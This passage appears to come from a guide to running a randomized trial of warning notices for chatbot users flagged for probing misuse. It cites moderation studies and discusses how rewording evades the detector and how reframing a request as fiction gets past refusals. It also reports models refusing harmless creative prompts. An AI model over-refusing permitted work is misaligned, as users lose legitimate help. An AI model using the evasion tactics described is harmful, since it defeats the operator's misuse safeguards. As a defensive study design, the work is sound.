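| Twitter | A prompt before posting | 219,052 | 6.4% fewer offensive replies |
| Twitter | A warning about suspension | 4,327 | 10% less hateful language for a week |
| Pigg Party | A mild warning and a list of rules | 25,686 | 22% fewer violations among women in the first two weeks, no clear change among men |
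| Roblox | A one-day suspension instead of a one-hour one | 511,304 | 6.7% fewer people reoffended |
| Roblox | Notifications and time-outs in chat | Not published | 5% fewer filtered messages |

Most of these effects are between 5% and 10%, much smaller than the drop of about a third on the Australian decoy websites. A company that plans its trial around the Australian result could easily miss a smaller effect.

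A general reminder may do even less. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed people one of seven messages, for example about social norms or empathy, as they entered a simulated social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how the 4,081 participants engaged with harmful posts. Yildirim and colleagues tried six wordings, and the two that stressed the consequences of a suspension seemed the weakest. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so it is unclear whether a notice should stress punishment.

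### Four groups of flagged accounts

An account enters the trial when the detector first flags it for something mild, such as a request for a swear word. Chance then assigns it to one of four groups:

| Group | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| No message | The usual refusal |
| Reminder | The refusal and "Please follow our usage rules." |
| Review notice | The refusal and "Our staff may review this conversation." |
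| Consequence notice | The refusal and "If you keep making requests like this, we may suspend your account." |

Every notice must be true, so staff have to review some flagged conversations and the company has to suspend some repeat offenders. The rules for both must be the same in all four groups. If the company suspended people only in the fourth group, the trial would measure the effect of suspensions as well as the notice. OpenAI's page on account warnings is a useful model for the wording. The page says that further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent closure, but a warning doesn't by itself mean the account is suspended.

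The company should also keep blocking forbidden output in every group. Otherwise the trial could cause harm, and users in one group might try again more often because their first attempt had worked. The company should leave serious requests, such as those for help with a poison, out of the trial and give them the usual response.

Many of the first flags will be false alarms. In the running example, the detector flags about 19,600 harmless accounts a week alongside 10,000 probers. Harmless users rarely make a real attempt later, so including them makes an effect harder to detect. Reviewers can label the message that brought each account into the trial, and the company can analyse the correctly flagged accounts separately. This doesn't bias the comparison, because users wrote those messages before they were randomly assigned to a group.

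All of a person's accounts should go into the same group. Gleason and colleagues did this on Roblox and kept counting violations on a person's other accounts during a suspension. While only the longer suspension was in force, it cut reoffending by 33%. A suspension that nobody could get around would have cut it by 100%, so many people had apparently switched accounts.

### What to count

The main outcome should be the share of accounts that make another probing attempt within 7 days. Measuring this share again at 30 days shows whether users have stopped or only waited. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) similarly uses one week and six months for Wikipedia users who broke the rules again after a block.

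The other outcomes need some care:

- **Severity.** The company should compare the number of severe attempts per 1,000 accounts, because average severity would rise if only mild attempts stopped.
- **Time to the next attempt.** Gleason and colleagues averaged this over people who reoffended. A notice that stopped only the most impatient users would lengthen that average even if nobody else waited longer. It is better to plot the share of all accounts that have tried again by each day.
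- **New accounts.** The company should count attempts from any account that it can link to the same person, including ones opened after the notice.
- **Harmless use lost.** This means fewer active days or fewer harmless messages. The Twitter prompts didn't noticeably reduce users' total replies, but the longer Roblox suspension cut first-time violators' playing time by 5.1%.

A second try after a refusal isn't always misuse. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested how well AI models help design interactive stories. One model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and another labelled several harmless prompts as cyber misuse. Trying again or explaining that the content was fictional sometimes got past such refusals. Software could easily mistake that explanation for a jailbreak, so reviewers have to judge what the user was asking for.

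### How many accounts the trial needs

Suppose that 10% of accounts in the no-message group try again within 7 days and that the company wants to detect a fall to 8%. The number of accounts needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 10% and *p*₂ is 8%. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a notice with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the trial would detect a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 accounts per group and 12,800 in all.

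This is a minimum, because comparing each of three notices with no message creates three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this and raises the requirement to about 4,300 accounts per group.

The size of the effect matters much more. A fall from 10% to 8% is a reduction of a fifth, but most of the social media trials found much smaller reductions. To detect a fall from 10% to 9.4%, the company would need about 38,000 accounts per group, even without the correction for three comparisons. With 3,200 per group, it would detect that fall about 13% of the time. The detector in the running example flags about 30,000 accounts a week, some of which it has flagged before, so the larger trial would take at least five weeks to fill. A smaller company could test just the consequence notice against no message.

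Adjusting for data from before the trial can reduce the number of accounts needed. Gleason and colleagues adjusted for each user's behaviour in the previous week, which removed 83% of the variance in the number of penalties in their larger experiment. This adjustment would help less with measuring repeat attempts on a chatbot, because accounts enter the trial at their first flag and have no earlier flags to adjust for. It should still work well for measuring harmless use.

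The company should also fix the end date in advance. If it checked the results every day and stopped at the first significant difference, it would get false positives far more than 5% of the time.

### When users reword instead of stopping

The main threat to the trial is that warned users may disguise their next requests, so the detector finds fewer attempts. Suppose that 10% of accounts try again in both groups, but a quarter of the warned users who do so reword their requests. The detector catches 95% of plain attempts and 30% of reworded ones:

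| | No message | Consequence notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Accounts that try again | 320 | 320 |
| Accounts that reword | 0 | 80 |
| Accounts that the detector catches | 304 | 252 |
| Apparent share that try again | 9.5% | 7.9% |

The notice seems to have prevented 17% of repeat attempts, and the difference is statistically significant, but nobody has stopped.

Something similar happened on Twitter. Users edited 22% of the replies that triggered a prompt. Katsaros and colleagues labelled 100 of these edits by hand and found that only 37 made the reply less offensive. In 18, the user only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Another 23 made no real change, and 3 made the reply worse. Twitter measured the prompts' effect with the same software that had triggered them. If that software missed every disguised word, these edits could explain about a fifth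 of the measured reduction, and replies that users disguised from the start would explain more of it. Yildirim and colleagues counted hateful tweets with a list of words, so they could also have mistaken new spellings for better behaviour.

To find out what warned users did, reviewers should read a week of messages from a random sample of accounts in each group, including accounts with no further flags. In the example, the accounts with no further flags include 16 hidden probers in the no-message group and 68 in the warned group. If reviewers checked 800 of these accounts from each group, they would expect to find about 4 and 18 probers, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Scaling these counts up to all accounts with no further flags, then adding the flagged accounts, gives a probing rate of about 10% in both groups. Sampling adds uncertainty, so the company should recruit more accounts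 than the formula requires.

The reviewers must not know which group an account belongs to, so someone has to first remove the notice from the conversation, along with replies such as "Are you going to ban me?" Reviewers would read 20 messages from each of 800 accounts, or 16,000 messages per group, and most would be private and harmless. The company should therefore limit this check to the no-message group and any group whose notice appears to work.

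### Falls that would have happened anyway

Accounts enter the trial just after a flag, and most would behave better afterwards even without a notice. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency for extreme behaviour to be followed by more ordinary behaviour. On Pigg Party, violations peaked around the day the software picked out a user and then fell quickly, whether or not the user got a message. In the example above, a company that warned everyone could truthfully say that 90% of warned users didn't try again within a week, even if the warning had no effect.

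*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. People swore less after moderators removed one of their comments, but the study found no significant difference in swearing between them and similar users who had a comment removed later.

### How long the effect lasts

The Twitter suspension warnings had no detectable effect beyond the first week. On Pigg Party, women's violations stayed lower for 12 weeks. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) reports that when Facebook deleted a comment and warned a first-time offender, the effect on later rule-breaking was largely stable for up to 28 days. These differences in how long the effects lasted are a good reason to follow accounts for at least 30 days.

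Repeated notices may also lose their effect. Twitter users became more likely to post a reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt. On Pigg Party, a third message had no clear effect, but Takano and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had got used to the messages or whether those who received three were already more persistent. A company can tell these explanations apart by sending another notice to a random half of the warned accounts that are flagged again.

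### Users who compare notes

Someone in the no-message group may see a screenshot of the consequence notice on a forum and become more careful. This would shrink the difference between the groups and make the notice look less effective than it is. Gleason and colleagues checked for a related problem by testing whether people with one-day suspensions reoffended more when more of their friends had received one-hour suspensions. They found no strong evidence of this.

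Most chatbots have no list of friends for such a test. A company can still assign everyone at the same school or workplace to one group, though this requires more accounts because people in the same place tend to behave alike. It should also watch forums for screenshots and check whether the difference between groups shrinks after a screenshot spreads.

### Running the trial without individual consent

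Asking users for consent would reveal that someone was studying their attempts, and knowing this might be enough to stop them. The decoy-site researchers faced the same problem because, as *Creating Honeypots to Prevent Online Child Exploitation* (2022) explains, participants had to believe the site was real. A university ethics committee approved the research, which carried little risk of distress and involved no illegal behaviour. According to CrimeSolutions, the researchers collected no identifying information except IP addresses.

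American rules for federally funded research allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers should tell participants about the study afterwards. These rules often don't bind companies running trials on their own users, but they are a sensible standard. Twitter relied on an internal review, and Roblox relied partly on its terms of service. Few people read such terms, so an outside ethics board should approve the plan.

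The company should exclude children and give all four groups the same protection. Nobody should lose an account because they were randomly assigned to the group without a warning, so the company can send everyone its standard warning before any suspension. This wouldn't affect the main outcome, because a user would already have made a second attempt by then.

Some harmless users will get a notice they find insulting. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, OpenAI customer horiyuko157 complains of getting a warning with little detail after ordinary web design work. Each notice should therefore include a way to appeal. This may also reduce misuse, since *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* reports that Wikipedia users who thought their block was unfair were more likely to reoffend, though that is only a correlation.

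### What to do with the results

Before the trial starts, the company should write down the smallest reduction that would justify a notice and what it will do in each case. "Attempts" in this table means the number counted after blind labelling, unless otherwise noted.

| Result compared with no message | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are lower at 7 and 30 days, and harmless use holds up | The notice deters users | Adopt it and lower the forecast by the measured amount |
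| Attempts are lower at 7 days but not at 30 | The notice only delays attempts | Use it during surges, and leave the long-term forecast alone |
| The detector finds fewer attempts, but reviewers don't | Users are rewording | Don't adopt the notice, and retrain the detector on the reworded attempts |
| Attempts fall on the original accounts but rise on new ones | Users are switching accounts | Count attempts per person, and make new accounts harder to open |
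| Attempts fall, but harmless users leave | The notice reaches too many of the wrong people | Test it again, showing it only after stronger evidence of misuse |
| All three notices work about equally well | Any message may be enough | Use the reminder, which is the least threatening |
| There is no clear difference, and the margin of error rules out a useful reduction | The notice doesn't help enough | Drop it and make no change to the forecast |
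| There is no clear difference, but the margin of error is wide | The trial was too small | Recruit more accounts in a new trial before deciding |
| Attempts or their severity rise | The notice provokes users | Stop showing it |
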